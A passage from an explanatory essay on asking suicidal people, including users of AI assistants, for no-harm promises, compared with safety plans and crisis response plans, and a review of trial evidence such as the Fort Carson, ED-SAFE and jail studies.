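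Asking for a promise can lead to both errors, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose 200 users have mentioned suicide, and 20 of them are in serious danger tonight. The assistant asks all 200 for a promise. Sixteen of the 20 agree, as do 171 of the other 180.

| | In serious danger | Not in serious danger | Share in serious danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised | 16 | 171 | 8.6% |
| Refused | 4 | 9 | 30.8% |

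Refusals are informative, since the risk among those who refused is three times the assistant's starting estimate of 10%, but nine of the 13 refusals are false alarms. Agreements carry almost no information, and 16 of the 20 people in danger gave one. The shares would change with other numbers, but agreement offers very little reassurance as long as people in danger agree nearly as readily as everyone else. A direct question about suicidal thoughts can reveal the same risk, and a user can answer it honestly without having to refuse anything.

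### Whether a promise to a machine binds

A user who promises an assistant to stay safe may well feel obligated to keep the promise. Whether they are obligated depends on what makes a promise binding, which philosophers disagree about.

T. M. Scanlon bases the obligation to keep a promise on the expectations the promise creates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) sets out his principle. In outline, A must do X if A has deliberately led B to expect X, knows that B wants to be assured of it, aims to give that assurance, and has good reason to think B is assured. The principle also requires that A and B know all this about each other. The obligation lapses if B consents to A not doing X, and special justification can override it.

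It is doubtful that an assistant wants to be assured of anything. A well-designed assistant also will not rely on the promise, for the reasons already given. Once the user realises this, they no longer have good reason to think they have assured anyone, so on Scanlon's account the obligation to keep the promise loses its basis.

*A simple theory of promising* (Owens, 2006) argues that promises exist because the recipient often wants authority over what the other person does, as well as information about what will happen. Owens argues that someone who has only predicted what they will do fulfils their duty by warning the other person if things change, but that a warning is not enough if they have promised.

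I think Owens's distinction between information and authority is one of the best arguments against asking for the promise, though he was not writing about suicide. An assistant needs to know how much danger a user is in, but it should not want authority over them. A user who says "I think I'll be all right, and I'll tell someone if that changes" gives the assistant the information it needs and takes on the one duty that is useful if the night goes badly, which is to tell someone.

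If a user's promise to stay alive gave the assistant authority to hold them to it, the assistant would also have the power to release them from it, which nobody should want a chatbot to have. The user could return at three in the morning and ask to be released, and an obliging assistant might agree.

Some philosophers think people can owe things to machines. Löhr (2022), in *Robot rights in joint action*, starts from small duties that arise when people do things together. If two people are walking together and one strides ahead, the other is entitled to ask them to slow down. Löhr argues that a robot without feelings could have such entitlements too, provided it could respond to criticism and refuse to cooperate. A present-day assistant can arguably do both within a conversation. But these duties exist to keep a shared activity going, and getting through the night is not something the user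 and the assistant do together. At most, Löhr's argument might show that the user has a duty to say "I need to stop now" before leaving a plan half-made, and it would be unkind for an assistant to insist on that.

*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* is more sceptical about chatbots taking part in such exchanges. It argues that promises always create commitments and entitlements between particular parties, and that chatbots leave a gap in responsibility.

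A no-harm promise is most naturally read as one the user makes to themselves, with the assistant as a kind of witness. The Encyclopedia entry describes Jorah Dannenberg's view that promises to oneself can protect choices we value from weakening with time and hardship. But it also quotes Hobbes's objection that anyone who can bind himself can release himself. By that reasoning, a user in crisis who wants to be released from the promise can release themselves.

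Experiments on whether people keep their word to AI systems mostly use games played for money. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 participants play this game with a new partner each round, exchanging messages before they chose. People broke their promises to cooperate more often with AI agents than with other people, even when the agents always kept theirs.

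*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) appears to find the opposite. Its players kept the same AI partner over many rounds and cooperated 84% of the time after a single chat beforehand, compared with 49% without one. Promises to cooperate were kept in 94–98% of cases. That figure mainly shows that the AI kept its promises, because it pools human and AI promises, and the paper's percentages imply that humans made only about 33 of some 960. Players who meet the same partner again also have a selfish reason to cooperate, which the players in Wang and colleagues' experiment lacked.

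Neither game is much like a suicidal crisis, where a person who breaks a promise is trying to escape pain, not to gain money. But Anwar and Georgalos cite earlier experiments in which people felt less guilty about exploiting an AI than about exploiting a person, and this finding may carry over. If users also feel less guilty about breaking a promise to an AI, they may find it easier both to break one and to admit it afterwards. The same guilt that would hold someone to a promise would also keep them quiet about breaking it, so an assistant that asks for a promise cannot expect one effect without the other.

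### Answering a promise that the user offers

These reasons for not asking for a promise don't justify refusing one that a user offers, perhaps to steady themselves or to thank the assistant for listening. The Encyclopedia entry quotes Stephen Darwall's comparison of a promise to a gift, which the recipient is free to refuse, but here a refusal could easily sound like "I don't believe you". The assistant can tell the user that it believes they mean the promise but doesn't know how the night will go.

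The opposite mistake is to treat "I promise" as permission to return to ordinary talk. Suppose a user writes, "I promise I won't do anything. Anyway, can you look over my CV?" The assistant says it is glad to hear that and starts correcting the CV. An hour later the user asks a question that the assistant would have treated warily before the promise, and the assistant simply answers it. The assistant is showing the false calm that Kroll describes. A developer could make the problem worse by counting a promise as a sign that the conversation had ended well. The assistant can still help with the CV, since an ordinary task can be a welcome distraction, but it should ask about the danger first and take what the user has said into account for the rest of the conversation.

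In the invented conversation at the start, the user wrote, "I promise I won't do anything tonight." A good reply begins by taking this seriously: "Thank you for telling me that. It sounds as though part of you wants to get through tonight, and I'm glad." The assistant then asks directly about suicidal thoughts, even though the promise might seem to make the question unnecessary: "I believe you mean it. I'd still like to ask how things are right now. Are you having thoughts of killing yourself?"

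Suppose the user answers, "Sort of. Not as bad as earlier." The assistant asks whether they have thought about acting on those thoughts tonight, and whether anything they might use is close by. If the user says they are about to act, or have already hurt themselves, the assistant should urge them, before discussing anything else, to call emergency services at once and get someone nearby to come to them.

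If the danger is less immediate, the assistant makes it easier for the user to report a relapse by saying, "If it gets worse later, you won't have let me down. I'm an AI, and you don't owe it to me to feel better tonight. It would just mean you need more help, and you can tell me or anyone else that." Whiteside wants chatbots to say they are machines whenever suicidal thoughts come up, and here the reminder also relieves the user of any obligation to the assistant.

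The assistant then focuses on the next few minutes rather than the whole night, and asks, "Is there someone you could be in touch with now?" The user mentions a sister who is usually up late. The assistant suggests a short message, such as "Rough night, can you ring me?", and asks whether the user would be willing to send it before they carry on talking. It also asks what the user will do if she doesn't reply. They agree that the user will contact a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States, if she hasn't replied within fifteen minutes. When the user next writes, the assistant asks whether the sister has answered.

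*Empty Commitments* breaks an agent's promise down into who owes it, whom it is owed to, the action, the condition that triggers it, the time allowed and the terms of release. Most of that list is useful for checking what a user has agreed to in a next-step agreement, though the agreement does not need to be owed to the assistant. "I'll message my sister now, and if she hasn't replied in fifteen minutes I'll contact the crisis line" includes two actions, a trigger and a time limit. "I won't do anything tonight" has a time limit but no action.

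The user should choose the step, and it should be small enough for them to take in their present state. Where possible, it should involve another person. Whiteside suggests that a chatbot tell someone in acute crisis, "Let's get you through the next 10 minutes", while connecting them to a crisis line. Ten minutes is short enough that the assistant can often find out within the same conversation whether the step helped.

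Next-step agreements often fail too, as the missed follow-up calls in Mishara and Daigle's study show. An assistant should expect that some users won't send the message, and should use this to learn what they find difficult. Perhaps the sister was part of what went wrong that day. The user can say "I couldn't do it" with much less shame than "I broke my promise", and the assistant can suggest something easier. Like a promise, an agreed step doesn't prove that the user is safe, so the assistant should keep asking about suicidal thoughts even after the user sends the message.

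### Hard cases

A user may say, "I promise, but just for tonight." Drye and the Gouldings would have taken the short period as a sign of greater danger. It could also be honesty from someone who knows they can't speak for next week, or it might mean they have something planned for tomorrow. The assistant can't tell which from the promise, so it should ask, "What's happening tomorrow?" It should not bargain for a longer period, because a user who gives way and says "fine, a week" has told it nothing new. It can help more by agreeing one step for tonight and another for the morning, such as ringing the doctor's surgery when it opens.

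Sometimes a user promises in order to end the questions: "OK, I promise. Can we please stop now?" A promise is weaker evidence of safety when refusing to make it has unwelcome consequences. Boehm and Campbell described a teenage peer-support line that traced calls when callers seemed at risk and would not agree to a no-suicide contract. Most callers agreed, and any who knew about the tracing had an obvious reason to. An assistant can remove this incentive by making clear that the user can change the subject without promising anything. It might say, "We can talk about something else, and you don't have to promise me anything for that. Can I check one thing first? Are you safe right now?" If the user has already described a plan or an intention to act soon, one check is not enough, and the assistant should keep steering the user towards someone who can be with them. If the user has not described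 either, further questions are likely to teach them what to say next time to avoid being asked.

The clearest case is a promise offered in exchange for information about methods of self-harm, such as "I swear I won't use it, I just want to know." Whiteside says that chatbots must block such requests every time. The user may be telling the truth, but they will still have the information after the promise has stopped restraining them, and the assistant cannot take it back. The assistant should refuse without accusing them of lying: "I won't help with that, whatever you promise. I'm not saying I don't believe you." The request is also a reason to ask about suicidal thoughts again, even if the user answered that question ten minutes ago.

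## The safety plan and how it differs from a promise

A next-step agreement covers the next few minutes, while a safety plan is a series of such steps that a person works out before the next crisis. Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown designed theirs mainly for emergency departments, where staff usually assessed a suicidal patient's risk and, if they did not admit the patient, sent them home with a referral. Many patients never followed up. *Safety Planning Intervention* (Stanley and Brown, 2012) cites research in which 11% to 50% of people who had attempted suicide refused outpatient treatment or dropped out very quickly. Stanley and Brown wanted a plan that a patient could finish in one visit of 20 to 45 minutes and use even if they never came back.

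### The six steps

The plan begins with warning signs, so the person knows when to use it. A sign can be a thought, a mood, a situation or a habit, such as drinking more than usual. Specific signs work better than vague ones because the person is more likely to notice them.

The second step is to do something alone, such as walking, listening to music, showering or doing chores. These activities are meant to distract the person until the urge weakens and don't need to solve whatever is wrong. If they don't help, the third step is to contact someone or go somewhere with other people, such as a café or a place of worship. The person doesn't have to mention suicide to anyone at this stage.

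In the fourth step, the patient tells a relative or friend, chosen beforehand, that they are in crisis. Someone who is good at distracting the patient may be a poor choice here, so the clinician asks whether telling this person could make the crisis worse. The fifth step lists professionals and crisis lines, including some that answer at night. It should include only professionals the patient is willing to contact.

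The sixth step is means safety, which the person carries out before a crisis, often with a relative's help and for an agreed period. Clinicians ask every patient about firearms and prefer that someone else remove any firearm, because a patient who hands it over has to handle it first. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* (Foster, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) advises against asking young people who have no current suicidal thoughts which means they would use if they did.

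Stanley and Brown illustrate the plan with a 28-year-old man who had attempted suicide after arguments with his girlfriend. His warning signs include those arguments and urges to drink. He can play the guitar, work out or watch sport on his own. He lists an Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) meeting, a cousin and a coffee shop for distraction, and his mother and his AA sponsor for help. He does not list his girlfriend as a contact.

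The steps run from self-help to outside help partly to build the patient's confidence. Stanley and Brown argue that people who get through part of a crisis on their own may feel less at the mercy of their suicidal thoughts. The order is also practical. A person can walk the dog at three in the morning without needing anyone to answer the phone, and, as Foster and colleagues point out, the early steps don't require the person to reveal that they are in crisis. Someone unwilling to start by calling a crisis line may therefore still start the plan.

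A step-by-step plan like this could delay help if people think they must complete every step in order. Stanley and Brown therefore say that a patient who feels unable to stay safe even briefly should go straight to an emergency service, and that patients may leave out any step they don't want to use. Their sample plan doesn't include the instruction to skip ahead, so a patient in danger would have to remember it. Writing it on the plan would be safer.

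When to discuss means safety is more debatable. Stanley and Brown put it last because they expect patients to be more willing to give up access to means once they see other ways of coping. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Jobes and Chalker, 2019) describes a similar plan that puts it first, as part of a therapy Jobes developed. Jobes and Chalker note that nobody had studied that plan separately from the therapy, so the evidence doesn't show which order is better. If the person is in danger and the means are close by, it is hard to justify leaving the subject until the end of a 45-minute conversation.

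Many hospitals provide only part of the plan. In a survey of 513 emergency nursing directors that Foster and colleagues cite, 79% said their departments routinely gave patients a list of professionals or agencies to contact, but only 15% provided all the recommended elements. That list is the plan's fifth step, so a patient who goes home with nothing else is missing the four easier steps before it.

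### The conversation around the form

Stanley and Brown want the clinician and patient to write the safety plan together. They reject both a list that the clinician writes for the patient and a form that the patient has to complete without help. In *Safety Plan Treatment Manual to Reduce Suicide Risk* (2008), written for clinicians who treat veterans, they begin by having patients "tell their story" of what happened before, during and after the last crisis. Lohani notes in *Collaboration matters* that several other treatments for suicidal people use the same approach. In his training slides, *Crisis Response Planning for Suicidal Patients*, Bryan suggests questions to keep the story moving, such as "What happened next?" and "What were you saying to yourself at that point?"

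The person's account of the crisis provides much of the plan's content. If a man mentions that he stopped answering messages two days before the crisis, and that the urge eased while he was mending a bicycle, he has supplied a warning sign and a coping step. The clinician writes them down in the man's own words, because at two in the morning he is more likely to recognise "I go quiet on everyone" than "social withdrawal".

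The clinician then asks how likely the patient is to be able to take a given step in a crisis. If the patient has doubts, they discuss what might get in the way and either remove the obstacle or choose another step. Some patients don't want to call a professional because they fear being sent to hospital, so the clinician discusses with them what they expect to happen. Others dislike the name "safety plan", and the manual suggests calling it "Plan B". Once the plan is complete, the clinician asks how likely the patient is to use it when the warning signs appear.

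A safety plan includes a commitment, since the manual tells clinicians to hand over the original document once patients say they are willing to use it. But patients agree to try certain actions, and they estimate how likely they are to do so. They can lower that estimate without breaking their word. If they later skip a step, the manual tells clinicians to review and revise the plan.

Asking a patient whether they will follow a step in their safety plan can sound much like a contract for safety. For the contract in *Effect of crisis response planning vs. contracts for safety on suicide risk* (Bryan, Mintz and colleagues, 2017), therapists asked soldiers whether they thought they could keep themselves safe if they went home that day. Both questions call for a prediction, but the contract question is about the outcome. A soldier who answered no might reasonably have expected to be admitted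 to hospital. When a patient says they probably won't follow a step in the plan, such as ringing their sister, the clinician asks why and changes the plan.

The likelihood question can lose this advantage. If patients learn that they can't go home until they have a finished plan, "very likely" becomes the answer that lets them leave, as agreeing to a contract did. Stanley and Brown suggest a role-play in which the patient describes having a crisis, finding the plan and following each step. This is a better check than a polite yes because it quickly reveals if the patient doesn't know where they would keep the plan.

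Honest answers may also help the clinician judge risk. Foster and colleagues cite a study of young emergency patients in which those less confident that they could carry out steps such as calling a crisis line later made more suicide attempts. The least confident patients may have been the most unwell, so the study can't show that raising confidence prevents attempts. Clinicians still have reason to take an answer like "I don't think I'd do that" seriously.

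### The crisis response plan

The crisis response plan follows much the same method as the safety plan, but the patient writes it by hand on an index card instead of filling in a form. In Bryan's version, the card covers warning signs, things to do alone, reasons for living, supportive people and emergency contacts, and the patient finishes by rating how likely they are to use it. It has no separate step for people who serve only as a distraction. It also has no step for means safety, so a clinician who uses the card has to raise that subject separately. The version that Bryan and colleagues tested had no such step either, although Stanley and Brown describe crisis response planning as including it.

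An earlier example by Rudd, Mandrusiak and Joiner shows how much depends on choosing the right warning sign. They wrote it for someone who thought about suicide every day, so an ordinary suicidal thought couldn't serve as the sign, and the plan starts when the person is already preparing to act. The person then works out what is upsetting them, writes down more reasonable responses to their thoughts, rereads conclusions from therapy, and spends at least thirty minutes doing something that helps, such as exercising or calling a best friend. They repeat all of this before calling the emergency contact. That is a lot of reading and writing for someone so close to an attempt, and the same steps would be much more realistic if the plan started at an earlier sign.

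Reasons for living are the main addition. The therapist asks what makes life worth living, invites the patient to tell a story about it, and has them write the reasons on the back of the card. The 2017 trial found no difference between soldiers whose plans included reasons for living and those whose plans did not, but each group had only about 32 people, too few to rule out a useful effect. Bryan, Mintz and colleagues (2018) found in *Effect of crisis response planning on patient mood and clinician decision making* that discussing the reasons produced a larger immediate rise in positive emotions. Soldiers who discussed them were also less likely to be admitted to a psychiatric ward, even though clinicians rated the risk similarly in all groups.

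### Why planning ahead might help

*Recent advances in understanding and managing self-harm in adolescents* gives the usual argument for writing a plan beforehand, which is that people overwhelmed by emotion find it hard to think of coping steps and choose between them. Psychologist Peter Gollwitzer's work on implementation intentions describes more exactly how a plan could help. A goal intention has the form "I want to achieve X". An implementation intention adds when, where and how, in the form "If I am in situation Y, then I will do Z". According to Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011), this creates a strong link between the situation and the action, so that encountering the situation prompts the action. The person notices the situation more readily and has less to decide when it arises.

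A safety plan fits the if-then pattern well. The warning sign is the first "if", and the first coping step is its "then". If that step fails, the failure is the cue for the next one. The promise "I won't do anything tonight" is only a goal intention. Stanley and Brown trace their plan to cognitive therapy rather than to this theory, and their 2012 paper doesn't cite Gollwitzer.

The evidence for if-then plans in general is strong. Gollwitzer and Oettingen report an analysis of 94 studies with more than 8,000 participants, in which the plans improved people's success in reaching their goals by 0.65 standard deviations, a medium-to-large effect. Most of that evidence comes from behaviour other than self-harm, and trials with people who self-harm have been much less encouraging.

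Three of these trials used a "volitional help sheet", which lists tempting situations and possible responses for people to pair up. O'Connor, Ferguson and colleagues (2017), in *A brief psychological intervention to reduce repetition of self-harm in patients admitted*, randomised 518 people being treated at an Edinburgh hospital after a suicide attempt. All received usual care, and half also received the sheet. Over six months, 26% of those given the sheet returned to hospital after self-harm, compared with 28% of the others (odds ratio 0.90, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 1.39). The interval includes both a worthwhile benefit and some harm. The sheet seemed to reduce repeat episodes among patients who completed it and had previously been in hospital for self-harm, but the researchers had not planned that analysis and said it needed replication.

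In *Randomised controlled trial of a brief theory-based online intervention to reduce self-harm*, Keyworth, Leather and colleagues (2025) gave an online version to half of 1,040 British adults who had self-harmed at some time. It did not significantly reduce self-injury, suicidal thoughts or suicide attempts. They still open the paper by saying that if-then planning has been shown to reduce self-harm in hospital patients, a stronger claim than the Edinburgh trial supports.

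The third trial comes closest to comparing a plan with a promise. Paterson, Elliott and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence that implementation intentions reduce self-harm in the community*, recruited 469 people who had self-harmed in the previous three months. Half linked the situations that most tempted them to self-harm with responses, such as contacting a helpline. The researchers asked the other half to identify such situations and try not to self-harm in them. Despite the paper's title, the two groups did not differ overall three months later. In the situations they had planned for, people with plans did report less self-harm if they strongly intended to avoid it, or if they often had mental images of self-harm or suicide.

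The finding about intention points to a problem with applying the theory to a suicidal crisis. If-then plans help people act on a goal they already have, but in a crisis the person's wish to stay alive may be weakening. Reasons for living might help the person want the plan to work.

These trials don't show that safety plans fail. People chose their responses from a printed or on-screen list, and no clinician explored their last crisis or asked how likely they were to do what they had chosen. One option in Keyworth and colleagues' list was to "do something else instead of self-harming", which left people to work out what to do. A safety plan also involves other people and limits access to lethal means. But if safety plans prevent attempts, as the trials of whole plans suggest, the if-then link may not be the main reason.

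### A promise to take part in treatment

Rudd, Mandrusiak and Joiner's commitment to treatment statement falls somewhere between a contract and a plan. The patient agrees to attend sessions, speak honestly, set goals, do homework, take prescribed medication and use a crisis response plan when needed, but does not promise to stay alive. The three psychologists thought it unreasonable to ask someone in intense pain to give up the option of suicide for good, perhaps at a first meeting, before treatment had brought any relief. They would return to the question later, once patient and therapist knew each other well.

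These are mostly commitments to actions, so a missed session or skipped exercise is something the patient and therapist can discuss and fix. But the sample statement from Rudd and his colleagues ends less carefully: "In short, I agree to make a commitment to living." In their model conversation, the therapist explains that this means taking part in treatment and using emergency services when needed, but a patient who rereads the sentence alone could easily take it for a no-harm promise. The therapist also asks for a commitment of six months or longer, and the patient offers three, which is uncomfortably like negotiating a contract. Rudd and his colleagues define the statement as covering the clinician's obligations too, but their sample lists only the patient's.

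They recommended writing each statement by hand because a preprinted form could send the patient the wrong message. NADA's *Commitment to Treatment Template* (2021), for Australian drug and alcohol services, puts much of their wording into a preprinted form with a blank for the client's name. It also adds a clause about not leaving without permission, for services where that applies, which makes the statement read more like a set of house rules.

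The statement's creators acknowledged in 2006 that there was no direct evidence it worked. Researchers have since tested the crisis response plan, but there seems to have been no trial of the statement on its own. The statement also assumes that the person has a therapist. Someone talking only to an AI assistant has no sessions to attend and could commit at most to looking for treatment, perhaps by ringing a clinic in the morning.

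### A plan and a contract for the same person

Ellen is an invented patient who lost her job in January and came close to a suicide attempt last week. The table shows the plan she might write with her psychiatrist, Dr Reyes, alongside a no-harm contract. The contract includes a fallback, as many real ones do.

| | Ellen's safety plan | Ellen's no-harm contract |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | "Awake past two, doing sums about the rent. Not opening Martin's messages." | – |
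| Things to do alone | "Take the dog round the block. Radio on, tidy one cupboard." | – |
| People and places that distract | "The all-night diner on Fourth Street. Text Dee about the quiz team. I don't have to say why." | – |
| People to ask for help | "My brother Martin, any hour. He has a copy of this. If he's on shift, Aunt Carol." | – |
| Professionals and crisis lines | "988, call or text, day or night. Dr Reyes's office from 8:30. County Hospital emergency department." | "If I feel unable to keep this agreement, I will call Dr Reyes or go to the emergency department." |
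| Means safety | "Martin has taken away what we talked about and is keeping it until at least June." | – |
| If I can't wait | "Skip all this. Call 911 or get to the hospital, and don't stay on my own." | – |
| Promise about the outcome | – | "I will not harm or kill myself, accidentally or on purpose, before my appointment on March 14." |

Ellen is awake at twenty past two one morning, doing sums about the rent. Under the contract, she has no reason to do anything yet. Its fallback applies only when she feels unable to keep her promise, so she would have to recognise that at the worst point of the night and then admit it to the doctor she made the promise to. Under the safety plan, doing the sums is already a warning sign, and her first step is to put the dog on its lead.

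Suppose the walk doesn't help, Dee doesn't reply, and Ellen can't bring herself to wake Martin. She lies awake until dawn, and the urge passes. At her next appointment, Dr Reyes asks how far she got with the plan, and Ellen says she would have felt ridiculous ringing her brother at three in the morning. They agree on a one-word text that Martin will know means "call me". Under the contract, she would have kept her promise, and Dr Reyes might never have heard about that night.

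## What the trials of safety plans found

The most direct test of Ellen's two documents is a 2017 trial at Fort Carson, an American army post, in which Bryan and colleagues compared crisis response plans with a contract for safety. Larger studies have compared safety plans with ordinary care, but nearly all of them added follow-up phone calls, so it is hard to tell what effect the plan itself had.

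### A plan against a contract

The 97 soldiers in the trial had come for an emergency mental health appointment. All had thought about suicide in the past week or had attempted it at some time. A computer assigned 32 to a contract, 32 to a standard crisis response plan, and 33 to an enhanced plan that added reasons for living. The same four social workers delivered all three. Every soldier also received a risk assessment, supportive listening, a list of crisis services and a referral. Interviewers who did not know which group each soldier was in phoned the soldiers one, three and six months later.

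Five of the 32 soldiers with a contract attempted suicide within six months, compared with three of the 65 with a plan. One of those three, a soldier with an enhanced plan, died. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of attempts in the two groups over time, was 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.96). Bryan and colleagues describe this as a 76% reduction.

The result depends on eight soldiers, and its confidence interval runs from a 94% reduction to almost none. The paper's own test gave a p-value of 0.028. That test takes account of when attempts happened and when soldiers dropped out, but it relies on an approximation that works poorly with so few events. A two-sided Fisher's exact test, which the paper does not report, uses only the raw counts and gives a p-value of about 0.11, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. If one fewer soldier with a contract had made an attempt, that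 p-value would be about 0.21.

The soldiers given a contract were also worse off from the start, apparently by chance. They averaged 17.0 on a scale of suicidal thoughts, compared with 14.7 and 13.9 in the two plan groups. About two-thirds had attempted suicide before, compared with about half of those given plans. Bryan and colleagues show in their second paper on the trial that the contract group also scored about ten points higher for post-traumatic stress, and higher for depression and hopelessness. When the researchers adjusted for initial suicidal thoughts, the hazard ratio became 0.29 (0.06 to 1.18, p = 0.068), which is no longer statistically significant. The estimate moved only a little, so this imbalance probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though chance still might.

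Bryan and colleagues had hoped to enrol 360 soldiers, mainly to compare the two kinds of plan, but an administrative closure stopped recruitment for a year. They calculated that 96 would be enough to detect whether plans halved attempts compared with contracts, which seems optimistic. If 19% of soldiers with contracts attempt suicide, as the trial estimated after allowing for dropouts, a study of this size would detect a halving only about one time in four. Small trials tend to reach significance when chance has exaggerated the effect, so even if plans are better, the true reduction is probably smaller than 76%. Two of the researchers also earned fees for training clinicians to use crisis response plans, which is another reason to want an independent replication.

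Soldiers with plans did better on most of the other outcomes. Their suicidal thoughts declined faster overall, and after six months the average score was 6.7 with a contract, 2.9 with a standard plan and 2.0 with an enhanced one. At three months, however, soldiers with the standard plan scored slightly worse than those with a contract (6.8 against 5.3). Over the six months, soldiers with plans spent fewer days in psychiatric hospital but attended about as many therapy sessions as those with contracts.

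Soldiers rated their urge to kill themselves from 0 to 100 just before and after the first appointment. The average rating fell by about five points in both plan groups and rose by about two in the contract group. These changes were small. Following the plan's steps can't explain them, because nobody had yet used a plan in a crisis. Talking with the therapist while writing the plan may have helped, or soldiers may have felt better because they left with something practical.

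### What the trial can show about promises

The "contract" in this trial was only the question "do you think you would be able to keep yourself safe?", which calls for a prediction. The trial therefore tested something much weaker than the signed agreements hospitals used, and weaker than a user's "I promise I won't do anything tonight."

The trial also did not test the question on its own. In the plan sessions, therapists replaced the question with a plan, so the groups differed in two ways. The same results could occur if plans helped and the question did nothing, or if the question did harm and plans did nothing. The first explanation is far more plausible, but the trial needed a group with neither a plan nor the question to show which was right.

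The trial gives clinicians some reason to spend a session writing a plan with the patient instead of asking for reassurance that they will be safe that night. It gives no evidence that people who make a real promise not to harm themselves do worse than people who aren't asked for one, so the case against asking a user for such a promise still rests mainly on argument.

### Plans and phone calls in emergency departments

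Stanley and Brown, who developed the safety plan, published a much larger study with colleagues in 2018, *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care*. It followed suicidal patients who had visited veterans' emergency departments. Some received a safety plan and follow-up calls, and others received usual care. Over six months, suicidal behaviour was about 45% less common in the first group, whose members were also more engaged in treatment.

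This study was a cohort comparison, although people sometimes cite it as a randomised trial. It compared patients who had sought care in different places. Departments that offered the plan may have had keener staff, better links to clinics or less severely ill patients, and statistical adjustment can account only for measured differences.

The follow-up calls also make it harder to isolate the plan's effect. Bryan and colleagues, who describe preliminary data from the study, report that staff phoned patients weekly until they began outpatient treatment, which took 3.7 calls on average. The plan may have prevented some attempts, but so may a call on a bad day or an appointment that the patient would otherwise have missed.

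The outcome measure may have made the plan and calls look less effective than they were. Bryan and colleagues explain that the study counted reports filed by the veterans' health service when it learned of suicidal behaviour. Staff who phone a patient every week are likely to hear about more of this behaviour than staff who never phone.

The Emergency Department Safety Assessment and Follow-up Evaluation (ED-SAFE) research programme also tested safety plans as part of a larger package. Its first study ran in three phases at eight American emergency departments. Staff first screened only patients with psychiatric symptoms for suicide risk, then screened everyone, and finally added safety plans and phone calls. Psychiatric News' *Emergency Department Intervention May Reduce Suicide Attempts in At-Risk Patients* (2017) reports that about 20% fewer patients attempted suicide than under usual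 treatment, and that total attempts fell by about 30%.

The first ED-SAFE study did not randomise patients. Those who received the package visited the departments later than those who received usual treatment, so other changes in the departments or the local population could account for some of the improvement. According to AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, patients also filled in the plan themselves. Much of the human help came later, by phone. The study is therefore poor evidence for the joint conversation that Stanley and Brown consider important.

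Boudreaux and colleagues addressed some of these problems in ED-SAFE 2, published in 2023. Physician's Weekly's *Enhancing Suicide Prevention* describes it as a stepped-wedge trial, in which every site adopts the new approach but starts at a different time. Eight departments went through a baseline year, a year of introducing changes and a year of maintaining them. Specialists taught staff to find and fix gaps in their own suicide care, and clinicians began writing safety plans with patients.

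The US National Institute of Mental Health, which funded the work, reports in *Emergency Department Intervention Reduces Adult Suicide Risk* that patients seen in the maintenance phase were 30% less likely than those seen at baseline to have a suicide-related outcome in the next six months. The departments already screened everyone at baseline, so introducing screening can't explain the improvement. But better teamwork, staff training and regular review of records could explain it, alone or together with the safety plan.

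The outcome measure in ED-SAFE 2 could also make safety plans look less effective than they are. It combined suicide deaths and treatment for attempts with treatment for suicidal thoughts. Someone who noticed their warning signs, worked through their plan and went to hospital before harming themselves would count as a bad outcome, even though the plan had worked as intended. A study that counts only attempts and deaths avoids this problem but needs many more patients.

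### The jail trial

The strongest recent evidence comes from Weinstock, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention*. They recruited 800 people awaiting trial in two American jails who had attempted suicide or had suicidal thoughts with some intent in the past month. They randomly assigned half to write a safety plan with a clinician in jail and then receive four to eight calls from the same clinician after release. Both groups received monitoring for a year after release and referral in an emergency.

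The analysis covered the 655 participants who were released from jail into the community. Nearly nine in ten had attempted suicide before, and 85% had recent problems with alcohol or drugs. Assessors interviewed participants over the following year without knowing which group each was in, and the researchers checked medical records for all 655.

The main outcome was the number of suicide events, which included attempts, preparations for an attempt, suicide-related hospital stays and suicide deaths. People who received the plan and calls had 42% fewer events (rate ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.78) and 55% fewer attempts (0.45, 0.31 to 0.65). These differences are large, but the 42% is a reduction in events, not in the number of people who had one. The last three rows of the table use the trial's raw counts.

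| In the year after release | Standard care (313 people) | Plan and calls (342 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide events per person per year | 3.11 | 1.82 |
| Suicide attempts per person per year | 2.35 | 1.06 |
| People with at least one event | 53.4% | 54.7% |
| People with at least one attempt | 38.0% | 34.2% |
| People with ten or more events | 8.6% | 3.5% |

Slightly more than half of each group had at least one event, and the time to the first event was similar in both groups (hazard ratio 0.94, 0.73 to 1.20). The benefit came from people who would otherwise have had many events. If one person makes 4 attempts instead of 12 and another makes 1 either way, total attempts fall from 13 to 5, but the number of people who attempt stays at 2.

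Weinstock and colleagues acknowledge this pattern and suggest that it may reflect participants' severe histories. The pattern would matter a great deal to someone who has repeated crises, since each attempt can be fatal. But the trial does not show that a plan prevents or delays another crisis. It also could not show an effect on deaths. Three participants died by suicide, and the manner of another ten deaths was undetermined.

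A few people with very high counts can distort an average, so the researchers repeated the analysis with extreme values capped and found much the same result. However, participants knew whether a clinician was phoning them, and someone who has made more than ten attempts in a year may not remember them all accurately. Medical records help, but many attempts never lead to hospital care.

To find out how the intervention worked, the researchers also measured whether participants used more treatment, felt less alone, or knew and trusted the coping strategies in their plans. The groups did not differ significantly on any of these measures, and none explained even a tenth of the effect. If people were doing better because they had learned to use their plans, they should have felt more confident about using them. Perhaps the questionnaires did not detect the change. The plan may also have helped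 in some other way, or the clinician's calls may have produced most of the benefit, although participants received an average of only 2.4 calls.

### What happens when researchers pool the studies

A 2021 meta-analysis of safety plans and similar interventions combined six studies with 3,536 participants, none of them children or adolescents. Suicidal behaviour was 43% less likely among those who received the intervention (relative risk 0.57, 95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.80). Clinicians would need to treat about 16 people to prevent suicidal behaviour in one of them, which implies rates of roughly 15 in 100 without the intervention and eight in 100 with it.

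The pooled studies showed no significant effect on suicidal ideation. This is only weak evidence against safety plans, which are meant to get people through a crisis rather than to end suicidal thoughts.

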